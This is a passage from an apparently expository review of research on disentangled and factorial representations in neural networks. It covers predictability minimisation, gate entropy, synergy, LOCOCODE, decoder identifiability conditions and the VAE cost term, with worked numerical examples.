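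Barlow and colleagues also found that independent bits are easy to get when the probabilities of the inputs form a geometric progression, as those of keyboard characters in normal text nearly do. For example, four inputs with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 can be numbered in that order from 0 to 3 in binary. The first bit is then 1 with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 1/3. The bits are independent because multiplying their probabilities gives the right probability for every input, such as 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15 for the rarest.

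They also show that using more units can reduce the total entropy, meaning the sum of the units' individual entropies. Suppose that one input occurs 97% of the time and three others occur 1% of the time each. Any lossless code with two binary units has a total entropy of 0.283 bits. A code with three binary units, one for each rare input and all of them off for the common one, has a total of 0.242 bits, which is within 0.001 bits of the joint entropy. So the code with the fewest units may not be the one with the lowest total entropy.

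*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) trains the units of a code to be unpredictable from one another. Each unit has a predictor, a small network that learns to guess the unit's value from the other units. Training adjusts the predictors to reduce their errors and the units to increase them. A constant unit is easy to predict, so the units have to vary as well as be independent. This raises the sum of the units' entropies, which the method of Barlow and colleagues lowers. Schmidhuber's explanation is that their method searches the lossless codes for an independent one, while predictability minimisation starts with independent codes and looks for one that loses no information. By the identity, if the total correlation is zero, raising the sum raises the joint entropy, until the code holds all the information in the input.

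In toy tests with 16 equally likely patterns, one version of the method found a factorial code in nine runs out of ten. Another version, with a different input format and training schedule, did so in one run out of ten. In *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors*, Schmidhuber (1996) conceded that the method had not yet seen serious practical use. He then applied it to real images, where it learned detectors for edges and other simple features.

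### The entropy of a network's gates

Dong and Zhou predicted that making a network less complex would disentangle it. *Towards Theoretical Analysis of Transformation Complexity of ReLU DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) seems to prove the opposite. It studies networks of ReLU units, which act as gates: an open gate passes on a positive input, and a closed one outputs zero. As long as no gate changes, the network's final scores are a linear function of its input, plus a constant. Ren and colleagues measure a layer's complexity by the entropy of its pattern of open and closed gates across many inputs. If the same gates are open for every input, the complexity is zero.

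Let a_d be the activation rate of gate d, the share of inputs for which it is open, and let h(a_d) be the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability a_d. Applied to the gate pattern Σ_l of layer l, the identity becomes

H(Σ_l) + TC(Σ_l) = h(a₁) + h(a₂) + … + h(a_D).

If the activation rates are fixed, so is the right-hand side, and any fall in complexity comes with an equal rise in total correlation. For example, two gates that are each open half the time have 2 bits of entropy if they are independent. If they always open and close together, they have 1 bit of entropy and 1 bit of total correlation.

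Ren and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained 21 copies of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and 21 fully connected networks, each from different starting weights. They gave both designs last layers of the same width to make the gates comparable. Across these 42 networks, lower gate entropy was associated with higher total correlation. The same was true of 21 ResNet-20s, which are deeper and have shortcuts between layers.

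This result is expected because the relation is an identity and is also largely built into the estimates. Ren and colleagues estimate entropy and total correlation by comparing the gate patterns of pairs of pictures, and the same term is subtracted in the entropy estimate and added in the total correlation estimate. The experiment mainly confirms that the networks had similar enough activation rates.

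The result also doesn't directly refute Dong and Zhou, because Ren and colleagues use "disentangled" differently. They mean that the gates are independent, not that each factor has its own unit. For example, a layer could hold the disc's position in one unit and its size in another, with a constant added to each so that both gates are always open. Its gate entropy and total correlation would both be zero. They would also be zero if the two units held 45-degree mixtures of position and size, so neither measure distinguishes the two codes.

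High total correlation is not always a bad sign. Ren and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. A two-layer network may be too simple to extract meaningful features from complex photographs, so its units stay as entangled as the pixels. A large network that only has to recognise digits may find a few reliable features and represent them many times over, and this redundancy does not reduce its accuracy.

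Ren and colleagues went on to add the gate entropy to the training cost:

Loss = Loss_task + λ Σ_l H(Σ_l).

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy is hard to compute because it depends on the probability of each gate pattern, and even 100 gates have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate these probabilities. It starts from a distribution in which the gates are independent and learns a correction that makes the patterns it observes more likely. Training alternates between this network and the main one, whose weights change to make its gate patterns more predictable. Because a gate switches abruptly between 0 and 1, Ren and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradients. These additions made training 1.5 to 4 times slower. An epoch (one pass through the training data) for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10,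 a dataset of small photographs, took 218 seconds instead of 64.

The penalty usually reduced complexity, and it also narrowed the gap between training loss and test loss. In one kind of network, test loss fell considerably. The new penalty was better at reducing complexity while preserving accuracy than standard penalties on absolute or squared weights. An attacker also had to change a picture more to make a penalised network misclassify it. Training a network to resist such attacks lowered its gate entropy in 11 of the 12 layers that Ren and colleagues compared.

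Some of these entropy values may be too low. Ren and colleagues measured them on 2,000 pictures, and their estimator cannot return more than log₂ 2000 = 10.966 bits. The third layer of the normally trained LeNet scored exactly that maximum. Its true complexity could be far higher, so the estimate is of little use for comparing that layer with more complex ones.

Ren and colleagues point out that the penalty need not entangle the gates, because training with it can change how often they are open. Two independent gates that are each open half the time have a joint entropy of 2 bits. If each is open only a tenth of the time, the entropy falls to 0.938 bits, but the gates are still independent. Ren and colleagues' results support adding complexity to the training loss, but they do not report total correlations for the networks trained with the penalty, so the results don't show how it affects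 the units' independence.

*A note on the expected minimum error probability in equientropic channels* (2016) makes a similar point about codes that carry as much information as possible. If the entropy of each unit is fixed, the joint entropy is highest when the units are independent. If the unit entropies can change, a code with dependent units may carry more. Two fair bits that agree 90% of the time have a total correlation of 0.531 bits, but their joint entropy is 1.469 bits, compared with 0.938 bits for the two independent gates that are rarely open.

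### When the factors themselves are correlated

Those two fair bits could be the size and hue of a disc. Suppose that half the discs are large and half are small, half are red and half are green, and 90% are either large and red or small and green. A code with one unit for size and one for hue has unit entropies that add up to 2 bits. A second code replaces the hue unit with one that is 1 if the disc has the usual colour for its size. This unit is 1 with probability 0.9 and is independent of size, so the sum falls to 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits, which is the joint entropy. Minimising the sum therefore selects the wrong code, which has units for size and "usual colour" but none for hue.

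This is a serious problem for independence as a definition of disentanglement, since many real factors are correlated. An animal that only wants to notice unusual discs doesn't have this problem, and Barlow originally wanted independent units for a similar purpose. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001), he later concluded that he had put too much emphasis on compression. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, whereas the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so the brain doesn't seem to minimise the number of units. A compressed code also typically has many units active at once and none that responds to only one thing, which makes it hard to count how often any particular thing occurs. Barlow still saw merit in factorial codes because they make the statistical structure of the input explicit, but he doubted that an entropy-based measure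 of redundancy was the right one for the brain.

Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, propose a different target. Units have synergy if they jointly carry information about something that none of them carries alone. The simplest measure is the information that all the units together give about a variable X, minus the sum of what each gives individually:

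I(Z₁, …, Z_m; X) − Σ I(Z_j; X).

In the discs example, size alone gives 0.531 bits about hue, the "usual colour" unit alone gives none, and together they give the full 1 bit, so the synergy is 0.469 bits. In a code with a separate unit for hue, that unit alone gives the full bit.

Ver Steeg and colleagues illustrate this with a version of "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In this version, grue things are green by day and blue at night, and "bleen" things are the reverse. One has to know the time to know what colour a grue object will look. "Usual colour" works the same way, because one has to know the disc's size to know which colour it means.

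Synergy can also distinguish codes that have the same total correlation. If a and b are independent fair bits, the codes (a, b) and (a, a XOR b) both have a total correlation of zero. Suppose one pixel shows a and another shows b. With the code (a, a XOR b), neither unit alone gives any information about the second pixel, but together they determine it, so there is 1 bit of synergy. With the code (a, b), there is no synergy because the second unit alone determines that pixel.

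The simple formula counts duplicated information more than once. Two units that are both exact copies of a fair bit X have a synergy of 1 − 2 = −1, so duplication can hide real synergy elsewhere. Ver Steeg and colleagues therefore minimise correlational importance, which is never negative. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best possible prediction of X from the units and a prediction that combines the evidence from each unit as if the units were independent given X.

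They build this into an autoencoder by calculating the decoder's weights with a formula instead of training them. The weights for a pixel depend only on how that pixel varies with each unit separately, not on how the units vary together, so the decoder cannot learn special rules for combinations of units. The encoder is still trained, and it has to make each unit informative on its own to get good reconstructions.

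For a test, Ver Steeg and colleagues made pictures of three-letter words from handwritten characters. They chose eight possible letters for each position, which gives 512 combinations. They trained each method on the 149 combinations that are English words and tested it on the rest. Each method had nine units, because three binary units can distinguish the eight letters in each position. None of the methods had information about which pixels were adjacent. That information would have made the letters easy to separate.

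The main score measures how far a unit's influence spreads across the three positions. For each unit, it is the entropy of how the unit's squared decoder weights are divided among the positions. The average over the units is 0 if every unit affects only one position. The new method, MinSyn, has one version for binary variables and one for Gaussian variables.

| Method | Spread across positions | Error on training words | Error on new combinations |
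|---|---|---|---|
| MinSyn, binary | 0.558 | 12.94 | 48.12 |
| MinSyn, Gaussian | 0.670 | 58.68 | 91.26 |
| ICA | 0.824 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
| InfoMax, another independence method | 0.849 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
| Principal components | 0.950 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 1.07 | 35.98 | 73.67 |
| Autoencoder with noisy inputs | 1.08 | 38.26 | 76.40 |

Both versions of MinSyn separated the letters better than any other method, although even the better score is well above 0. Ver Steeg and colleagues attribute the failure of ICA and InfoMax to English spelling, which makes the letters in a word dependent. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the methods on all 512 combinations, where the letters would be independent. Seeking independence was still of some use here, since ICA did better than principal components, even though it starts from the same nine components, and much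 better than the ordinary autoencoder.

They also argue that having separate units for separate letters should help the network reconstruct combinations it has never seen. The binary version of MinSyn had the smallest errors on both sets, as they predicted. But the Gaussian version separated the letters second best and had the largest errors, so good separation does not guarantee good reconstruction. The separation score only measures whether each unit carries information about a single letter position. Three units could share the information about the first letter in a thoroughly mixed way and still get a perfect score.

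Synergy depends on what the code has to predict. In the example with two fair bits, if the pixels had shown a and a XOR b instead of a and b, the code (a, a XOR b) would have had no synergy and (a, b) would have had 1 bit. Fisher length had the same problem in the example with two sensors, where it favoured whichever variables the sensor reported. Ver Steeg and colleagues accept this dependence. They imagine people who know two species of jellyfish, a poisonous grue one and a harmless bleen one. These people would find "grue" a more convenient word than "green".

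True factors can also have synergy. Suppose a disc is equally likely to be near a pixel or far from it, and equally likely to be large or small. It covers the pixel only if it is near and large. Position and size then have 0.19 bits of synergy about that pixel by the simple formula, and 0.10 bits by correlational importance. A single unit for "near and large" would have no synergy, so minimising synergy could favour it over separate units for position and size. Ver Steeg and colleagues suggest that an adjustable penalty on synergy might work better than strictly minimising it, since some synergy may be desirable or even necessary.

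## Do simple encoders and decoders separate the factors?

The entropies of a code's units don't account for the complexity of producing the code. A perfectly factorial code might need an encoder with millions of finely tuned weights. *Feature extraction through LOCOCODE* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1999) measures the complexity of the encoder and decoder instead. LOCOCODE, short for "low-complexity coding and decoding", looks for an autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs well and whose weights take few bits to describe. Twenty years before Dong and Zhou, the method had a complexity term that could be computed and used in training.

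Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the length of the decoder's description matters because brains and networks do more than transmit data. They have limited hardware for their mappings, so the bits that describe those mappings are scarce. This was a reply to the standard argument for ignoring the decoder's description, which was that a sender transmitting a large dataset sends it only once, so it adds almost nothing per picture.

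### Flat minima

The more a weight can change without spoiling the network's output, the fewer digits are needed to store it. Flat minimum search looks for a large box in the space of weights, with one side per weight, inside which every setting gives nearly the same output. A wide box takes few bits to locate, and halving the width of one side adds one bit.

Let y_k be the network's outputs, w_ij the weight from unit j to unit i, and W the number of weights. The output's overall sensitivity to a weight is

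s_ij = √( Σ_k (∂y_k/∂w_ij)² ).

The training cost is the mean squared reconstruction error plus λB, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

B = Σ_ij log s_ij² + W log Σ_k ( Σ_ij |∂y_k/∂w_ij| / s_ij )².

Both terms come from the volume of the box. Suppose each side has width c/s_ij, so that sensitive weights get narrow sides. The number of bits is then the sum of log s_ij, minus W log c. The first part gives the first term of B. The second term comes from c, which has to shrink if many weights can push the same output in the same direction at once. (B is twice the number of bits, up to a constant.)

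By the chain rule, the output's sensitivity to a weight is the product of the sending unit's activation, the slope of the receiving unit's activation function, and the receiving unit's influence on the output. The first term of B falls when any of these is small. Small activations make the code sparse. A sigmoid unit has a small slope when its value is near 0 or 1, so units tend to become binary. Units with little influence disappear, which determines the size of the code.

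The second term discourages overlap. For linear outputs, it contains the following quantity for every pair of code units i and u, where W_i is the list of weights from unit i to the outputs:

Σ_k |w_ki| |w_ku| / (‖W_i‖ ‖W_u‖).

This is 0 if the two units affect different pixels and 1 if they affect the same pixels in the same proportions, even with opposite signs. The simplest decoder therefore uses few units per pixel, with little duplication between units. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conclude that the code should consist of a few simple, separate features. That is a plausible reading of the formula, but they don't prove that minimising B recovers the true factors.

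In the earlier test with two numbers, where a sensor reports a disc's position and size, B does favour the separate code. With eight weights and no sigmoids, the first term is the same on average for both codes, while the second is 27.7 for the separate code and 30.7 for the 45-degree mixtures (using natural logarithms). But B, like Fisher length and absolute weights, favours whatever the sensor reports. Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled, which matters when comparing networks.

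### Ten bars

The main test used pictures of 5 by 5 pixels. Each of five horizontal and five vertical bars appeared independently with probability 1/5. A pixel where two bars cross is no brighter than any other lit pixel, so a picture is not the sum of its bars. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained a network with 25 code units on 500 such pictures. Training pruned 15 units, and the remaining ten were binary, with one for each bar. The network got one of 500 new pictures wrong, where an error means that any pixel was off by 0.3 or more.

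Ordinary autoencoders with 25, 15 and 10 code units had reconstruction errors of 0.19, 0.24 and 0.31, compared with a training error of 0.11 for LOCOCODE. They pruned no units, and their weights showed no recognisable bars. A second version of the task varied the brightness of the bars and added noise to every pixel. LOCOCODE again kept ten units, one per bar.

The table compares LOCOCODE with principal component analysis (PCA) and linear ICA. To calculate bits per pixel, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber divided each unit's range into 100 intervals, added up the units' code lengths as if the units were independent, and divided by 25.

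| Method | Units | Type of code | Bits per pixel, clean bars | Bits per pixel, noisy bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCOCODE | 10, found by training | Sparse and factorial | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| ICA | 10, set in advance | Almost sparse | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| PCA | 10, set in advance | Dense | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| ICA | 15, set in advance | Dense | 2.19 | 2.50 |
| PCA | 15, set in advance | Dense | 2.06 | 2.47 |

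With ten units, all three methods kept about the same amount of information, judging by how well a second network could reconstruct the pictures from the codes. ICA with ten units found traces of some bars but didn't separate them. The ranking doesn't depend on using 100 intervals. With ten, the noisy bars take 0.58 bits per pixel with LOCOCODE, 0.81 with ICA and 0.80 with PCA, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber report in *LOCOCODE Performs Nonlinear ICA Without Knowing the Number of Sources*.

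Ten exactly binary units, each equal to 1 a fifth of the time, would take only 0.29 bits per pixel, but LOCOCODE's code took 1.22 on the clean bars. This suggests that its "binary" units still vary somewhat around their two values.

The advantage was smaller on real images, where nobody knows the true factors. On an aerial photograph of a village, LOCOCODE needed 0.69 bits per pixel and the other two methods needed 0.80. On pictures of wood cells and striped wood, the methods were within 0.02 bits of each other when they used the same number of units.

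The bars suit this penalty unusually well because each bar affects five pixels and each pixel depends on only two bars. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber warn that LOCOCODE may be less useful when many causes jointly determine each input. For example, when several people talk at once, every microphone picks up every voice. Linear ICA can handle this case, but a penalty on overlap discourages the correct solution.

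### When the simplest code is not factorial

A set of smaller experiments shows how much the cheapest code depends on the form of the data. Each used eight different inputs. In the first, an input was a list of eight numbers, one of which differed from the rest, and all eight inputs were equally common. With five code units available, the network found a factorial code of three binary units in seven runs out of ten. (Independence was all it could find, since these inputs have no true factors. There are 840 ways to label eight items with three bits, even ignoring the order of the bits and which value is called 1.)

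When the two values in the lists were 0 and 1 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, and the network had eight code units, the code was almost entirely local, with one unit switched on for each input. The units in such a code are far from independent, because if one is active, all the others are off. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explain that an input of exactly zero makes its outgoing weights irrelevant, so "the third number is not zero" becomes a very simple feature to compute. This explanation is plausible, but they also changed the number of code units at the same time.

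The method produced sparse codes when some inputs were more common than others. Two inputs had probability 1/4, two had 1/8 and four had 1/16. With five units available, the most common inputs typically activated one unit, the next most common two, and the rest three. The method could not have found a compact code with independent units, because no lossless three-bit code for these probabilities is factorial.

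The case that fits the least-complexity proposal worst had a single input number, the sum of two independent factors. The first factor was 0 or 0.75, and the second was 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. One unit learned the first factor perfectly, but the network split the second between two units, one for when the first factor was low and the other for when it was high. The output sigmoid has a different slope in the two ranges, and using separate units was simpler than correcting for the slope. So the low-complexity code did not give each independent factor its own unit, even though the network had room to spare.

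### Which decoders determine the factors?

Later researchers proved that certain restrictions on the decoder are enough to recover the factors. Most of these restrictions concern the decoder's Jacobian, a table with one column per factor that shows how fast each pixel changes with that factor.

For example, an image could be a single row of pixels showing a bright bar on a dark background. The bar can be described by its centre and half-length, or by the positions of its left and right ends. The next table shows what happens at the two ends when each quantity increases slightly.

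| Quantity increased | Pixel at the left end | Pixel at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −1 (darker) | +1 (brighter) |
| Half-length | +1 | +1 |
| Left end | −1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | +1 |

Each row is a column of a Jacobian. The two descriptions are 45-degree mixtures of each other, apart from scale and sign. Which pair counts as the factors?

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes local isometry, meaning that a small step in the factors, in any direction, changes the picture by a distance equal to the step's length. This is written JᵀJ = I, where J is the Jacobian of the map from factors to picture. The bar's two ends satisfy this condition, and so do its centre and half-length after rescaling, so isometry doesn't distinguish between the two pairs. It does rule out most of the curved mixtures used in the impossibility theorem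 of Locatello and colleagues.

The distribution of the factors has to determine the rest. Horan and colleagues first run Hessian eigenmaps, an older algorithm that fits flat coordinates to each small neighbourhood of similar pictures and then joins them into one map. With unlimited data, this recovers the true factors up to a linear mixture. Linear ICA then undoes the mixture, provided the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian. For the bar, this method recovers the centre and half-length if those vary independently and uniformly, or the positions of the two ends if those do instead. The theorem also covers factors measured on stretched scales, as long as some rescaling of the factors makes the decoder isometric.

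Horan and colleagues tested this on eight sets of realistic pictures made by the image generator StyleGAN2. Each set had 3,000 pictures and two factors, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. On one set of cats, the average correlation between the learned and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder designed to find low-dimensional codes. The method separated the factors in all eight sets, whereas the ordinary autoencoders did no better than PCA. But the tests favoured the method, because the factors were directions that PCA had found inside the generator, the researchers sampled them independently and uniformly, and 3,000 pictures is a lot for two factors.

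In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) relax isometry by requiring only that the columns of the Jacobian be orthogonal, so different factors can change the picture by different amounts. They prove that this identifies independent factors if at most one is Gaussian, and dependent factors if these have bounded ranges and every combination of their values can occur. For example, large discs could usually be red, as long as some were green. The proofs also need other technical assumptions, including that any interaction between factors shows up when they vary one at a time.

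Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by x and y or by distance and angle. Both descriptions have orthogonal effects, so the requirement about combinations decides between them. On a rectangular field, every combination of x and y occurs, so the rule picks x and y. On a fan-shaped field, such as a baseball outfield, it would pick distance and angle. The "true" factors therefore depend on the shape of the field, even though the ball and the physics are the same.

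Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The models with a penalty for non-orthogonal columns recovered the factors much better than those without it, although both fitted the data equally well. Dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones. The impossibility theorem allows inductive biases such as restricting the decoder, although Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the theorem. They also argue that variational autoencoders contain a similar restriction (see the next section).

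*Mechanistic Independence* avoids assumptions about probabilities altogether. One of its conditions, Type D, is that different factors affect entirely different pixels. If both the true and the learned decoder satisfy it, the learned factors match the true ones, however strongly the factors are correlated. For the bar, this picks the left and right ends, whether or not those are what anyone wanted. Its other conditions allow some overlap:

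| Restriction on the decoder | Kind of condition | What else the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | Simplicity, loosely: small distances stay the same | Independent, non-Gaussian factors |
| Orthogonal columns | Independence of effects | Independent factors with at most one Gaussian, or bounded factors in all combinations |
| Different pixels for each factor (Type D) | Independence of effects | No assumption about probabilities |
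| Fewest non-zero entries when the factors are unmixed (Type S) | Simplicity | No assumption about probabilities |
| Overlapping pixels, but no factor's set inside another's (Type M) | Independence of effects, plus a simplicity condition on the learned decoder | A learned Jacobian no denser than the true one, and no convenient cancellations |
| No interactions between factors in the nth derivatives (Type H) | Independence of effects | Enough nonlinearity to tell the factors apart |

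Only some of these are simplicity conditions, and none counts the bits in a program or a set of weights. An isometric decoder, for example, can still produce very complicated images. Type S comes closest to the least-complexity proposal, since it assumes the true factors are the ones with the sparsest effects. This is an assumption about the world, and it is false if the true factors are the bar's centre and half-length. A search for the sparsest decoder would then find the bar's ends instead.

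For images, the conditions in *Mechanistic Independence* suit separate objects better than properties of one object. A disc's position and hue affect the same pixels, so Type D fails. It also fails for separate objects if one casts a shadow on another or partly hides it. Type S allows more overlap. When one number describes each object, it can fail only if objects share more than half of the pixels they affect, but Type S is intractable to optimise directly.

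The experiments therefore used a substitute penalty, which multiplies different factors' effects on each pixel and sums the products over all pixels. LOCOCODE's second term contains the same kind of product, divided by the overall size of each unit's effects. On synthetic data, the substitute worked well when the overlap was small, but training got stuck in bad solutions more often as the overlap grew. So training with a penalty may not find the sparsest decoder, even where that decoder is the right one.

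### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks with the same architecture and practically the same output. The much better organised one came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. An evolutionary algorithm changed the network's weights and gradually added neurons and connections.

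One of these evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its computation, then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. Because the only inputs are pixel coordinates, each neuron's activity can be displayed as a picture. The evolved network's neurons produce only 24 distinct patterns. Left–right symmetry appears early, and different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, which look like a disorganised patchwork and become symmetrical only at the output.

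In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, whereas changing single weights in the trained network only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because several separate parts represent one concept, and "entangled" because things that should be independent affect each other. LOCOCODE's split factor is a small example of fracture, and in that case it came from a complexity penalty.

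Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network contained the same clean features along different directions. They plotted principal components instead of neurons and moved along random directions in weight space, but the trained network still looked disorganised. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images, and it persisted in trained networks that used only ReLU units.

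This is good evidence that a network's output doesn't determine its internal organisation. The implications for complexity are less clear. The evolved network appears simpler, which fits Dong and Zhou's proposal, but Kumar and colleagues compared pictures of neurons rather than description lengths. The two search methods also differed in several ways at once, because Picbreeder networks started small, had no fixed target, and survived only if people liked the results. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent must produce fractured networks.

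Their "factors" are also unusual. The data contain only one skull, so the height of its mouth varies only when someone changes a weight. The result is about how easily a network can be modified, which may matter a great deal for learning, but it isn't a test of whether a code separates the factors that vary between inputs.

### Do the tasks matter more?

A rival explanation is that networks separate factors because their tasks require it, whether or not the networks are simple. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) proved a version of this for networks that answer many yes-or-no questions about the same hidden factors.

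Suppose a network receives a series of noisy pictures of a disc and has to judge whether its position is above 0.2, whether position plus size is above 0.5, and so on. Each question draws a straight boundary through the space of factors. The best possible answer is a probability, and that probability reveals the distance to the boundary:

distance = (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(probability),

where σ is the noise in one observation, t is the number of observations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ/√t is 0.1 and the probability is 84%, the best estimate is about 0.1 beyond the boundary. Two such distances from non-parallel boundaries fix both position and size. In general, the questions have to be at least as numerous as the factors and their boundaries have to point in enough different directions. Noise is essential, because without it every answer is simply 0 or 1 and the distance is lost.

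The network computes each answer by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its units. A sigmoid has nearly the same shape as Φ, so the weighted sums are nearly proportional to the distances, and a linear probe can recover the factors. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on problems with two factors, then fitted a linear probe on three quarters of the factor space and tested it on the remaining quarter. The probe explained 96% of the variance in that quarter, compared with 97% when it was trained on examples from every quarter. Small GPT-2-style transformers did well with fewer tasks.

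The theorem needs no complexity penalty and applies to any network that answers optimally, however complicated its encoder. It guarantees that the factors can be read out linearly, but not that each factor has its own unit. In both kinds of network, individual neurons responded to mixtures of the two factors. This is expected, because a boundary that is straight in terms of position and size is also straight in terms of their 45-degree mixtures. Like isometry, random questions of this kind rule out curved mixtures but not rotations. Questions that each concerned only one factor might also rule out rotations, but then the labels would be supplying the factors.

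Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found that the training task had large effects in networks that predict properties of molecules. The two factors were composition (which atoms a molecule contains) and geometry (how they are arranged). For 2,000 small organic molecules, Steier removed from the networks' codes everything that a linear function of composition could predict. Steier then tested how well a linear probe could use what was left to predict the HOMO–LUMO gap, an electronic property that depends strongly on geometry.

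| Architecture | Trained on the gap | Trained on energy |
|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | 0.533 | 0.310 |
| MACE | 0.439 | 0.081 to 0.101 |

Changing the task lowered PaiNN's share of variance explained by 0.223, whereas energy-trained PaiNN and SchNet, a different architecture, differed by only 0.048. Steier concludes that the training objective matters more than the architecture.

The choice of architectures affects that conclusion. Energy-trained PaiNN and MACE differ by more than 0.2, about as much as PaiNN's result changed when it was trained on a different task. But the energy-trained MACE networks may have been poor, because a linear probe explained only 29% to 34% of the variance in the gap even with composition left in. A MACE model trained on energies and forces for millions of more varied structures reached 0.364 on the main test, so the training data matter as well.

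It is also somewhat circular to train a network to predict the gap and then test how easily a probe can predict the gap from its code. When Steier instead probed for the energy of the molecules' vibrations at absolute zero, energy-trained PaiNN did better than gap-trained PaiNN, by 0.248 to 0.188. The training task evidently changes which information is easy to read out, but a linear probe can't determine whether the task gives composition and geometry separate units.

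## What does the cost term in variational autoencoders do?

Whereas LOCOCODE penalizes a network's weights, a variational autoencoder (VAE) penalizes the values in its code, and the penalty grows as the code stores more information about a picture. Most of the best-known methods for learning disentangled codes without labels are variants of the VAE.

### The cost of one value

In an ordinary autoencoder, a unit can hold a number with any number of digits. A VAE limits this by adding noise. For each picture x, the encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit. The decoder receives z = μ + σε, where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Training minimises

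Loss = E[−log₂ p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of noisy codes for the picture x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the picture given the code. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution for codes in general, usually an independent standard normal for each unit. The first term is the number of bits needed to correct the decoder's picture. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from the prior, is the cost of the code. For one unit it is

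½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1) nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits.

Suppose a unit stores a disc's horizontal position with σ = 0.1, and μ² averages 0.99 over the pictures. Then μ² + σ² averages 1, which cancels the −1 in the cost term, so the term averages −½ ln 0.01 = 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. This equals log₂ 10, the number of bits needed to specify one of ten equally likely values. Halving σ adds about one bit. If a unit has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, its output is pure noise and its cost term is zero.

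These bits are the length of a possible message. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) describes the VAE as a two-part code, in which the sender transmits z and then the corrections. If the sender rounds z to the nearest 0.001, the first part takes about 12 bits in this example, far more than 3.32. But the sender doesn't need that exact z, since any value that the noise could plausibly have produced would do. In bits-back coding, the sender uses the bits of a second message to choose among these values. The receiver reconstructs the picture, runs the encoder on it to get μ and σ, and works out the second message from the choice of z. This recovers about 8.7 bits, so the first part takes a net 3.32 bits. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (2019) shows that the expected length of such a message equals the VAE loss. According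 to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), sending the z that gives the shortest total message is generally less efficient.

The message doesn't include the decoder, which the receiver must already have. In the terms of the minimum description length principle, a VAE leaves out L(H), so the decoder's complexity isn't counted. If the decoder is flexible enough to model the pictures without help, the shortest message leaves the code empty. Using the code would make the message longer, because q only approximates the ideal distribution of codes for each picture. Chen, Kingma and colleagues showed that even perfect training would produce these empty codes, which many researchers had blamed on difficulties in training. They also made use of the effect by limiting the decoder to a small neighbourhood around each pixel, so that it could model texture by itself but needed the code for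 overall shapes.

### Raising the price

The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1. With β = 4, an extra bit in the code is worthwhile only if it saves at least four bits of corrections.

Suppose, in a linear example, that a normally distributed factor shifts the picture along one direction, with 100 times the variance of the decoder's output noise. At β = 1, the best setting is the one above, where σ = 0.1 and the cost term is 3.32 bits. At β = 4, the best σ is 0.2 and the cost term falls to 2.32 bits. In general σ² = β/100, so at β = 100 the unit is pure noise. A factor with a quarter of the variance would disappear at β = 25. Raising β therefore removes factors in order of how much they change the pixels, starting with the smallest changes, and this order may have little to do with how much the factors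 matter to people.

In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) replaced the penalty on the KL divergence with γ|KL − C|, where C is a target for the divergence. They set γ to 1,000 to keep the divergence close to C, and raised C from 0 to 25 nats (36 bits) over 100,000 training steps. They intended the network to first encode the factor that most improves its reconstructions, then add the others one at a time in separate units.

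To see the order in which a VAE encodes factors as its capacity increases, Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model that received the true factors of dSprites, a dataset of white shapes on a black background. Below about 7 bits, the model encoded only position, dividing the bits equally between horizontal and vertical. It added size at about 9 bits. The reconstructions had the right shape by 22 bits and the right rotation by 34. They then trained a real VAE on coloured dSprites, gradually increasing its capacity. This VAE had separate units for position, size, shape and rotation, and several for colour, and its reconstructions were better than those of earlier β-VAEs. They judged the separation by looking at pictures and didn't report a score.

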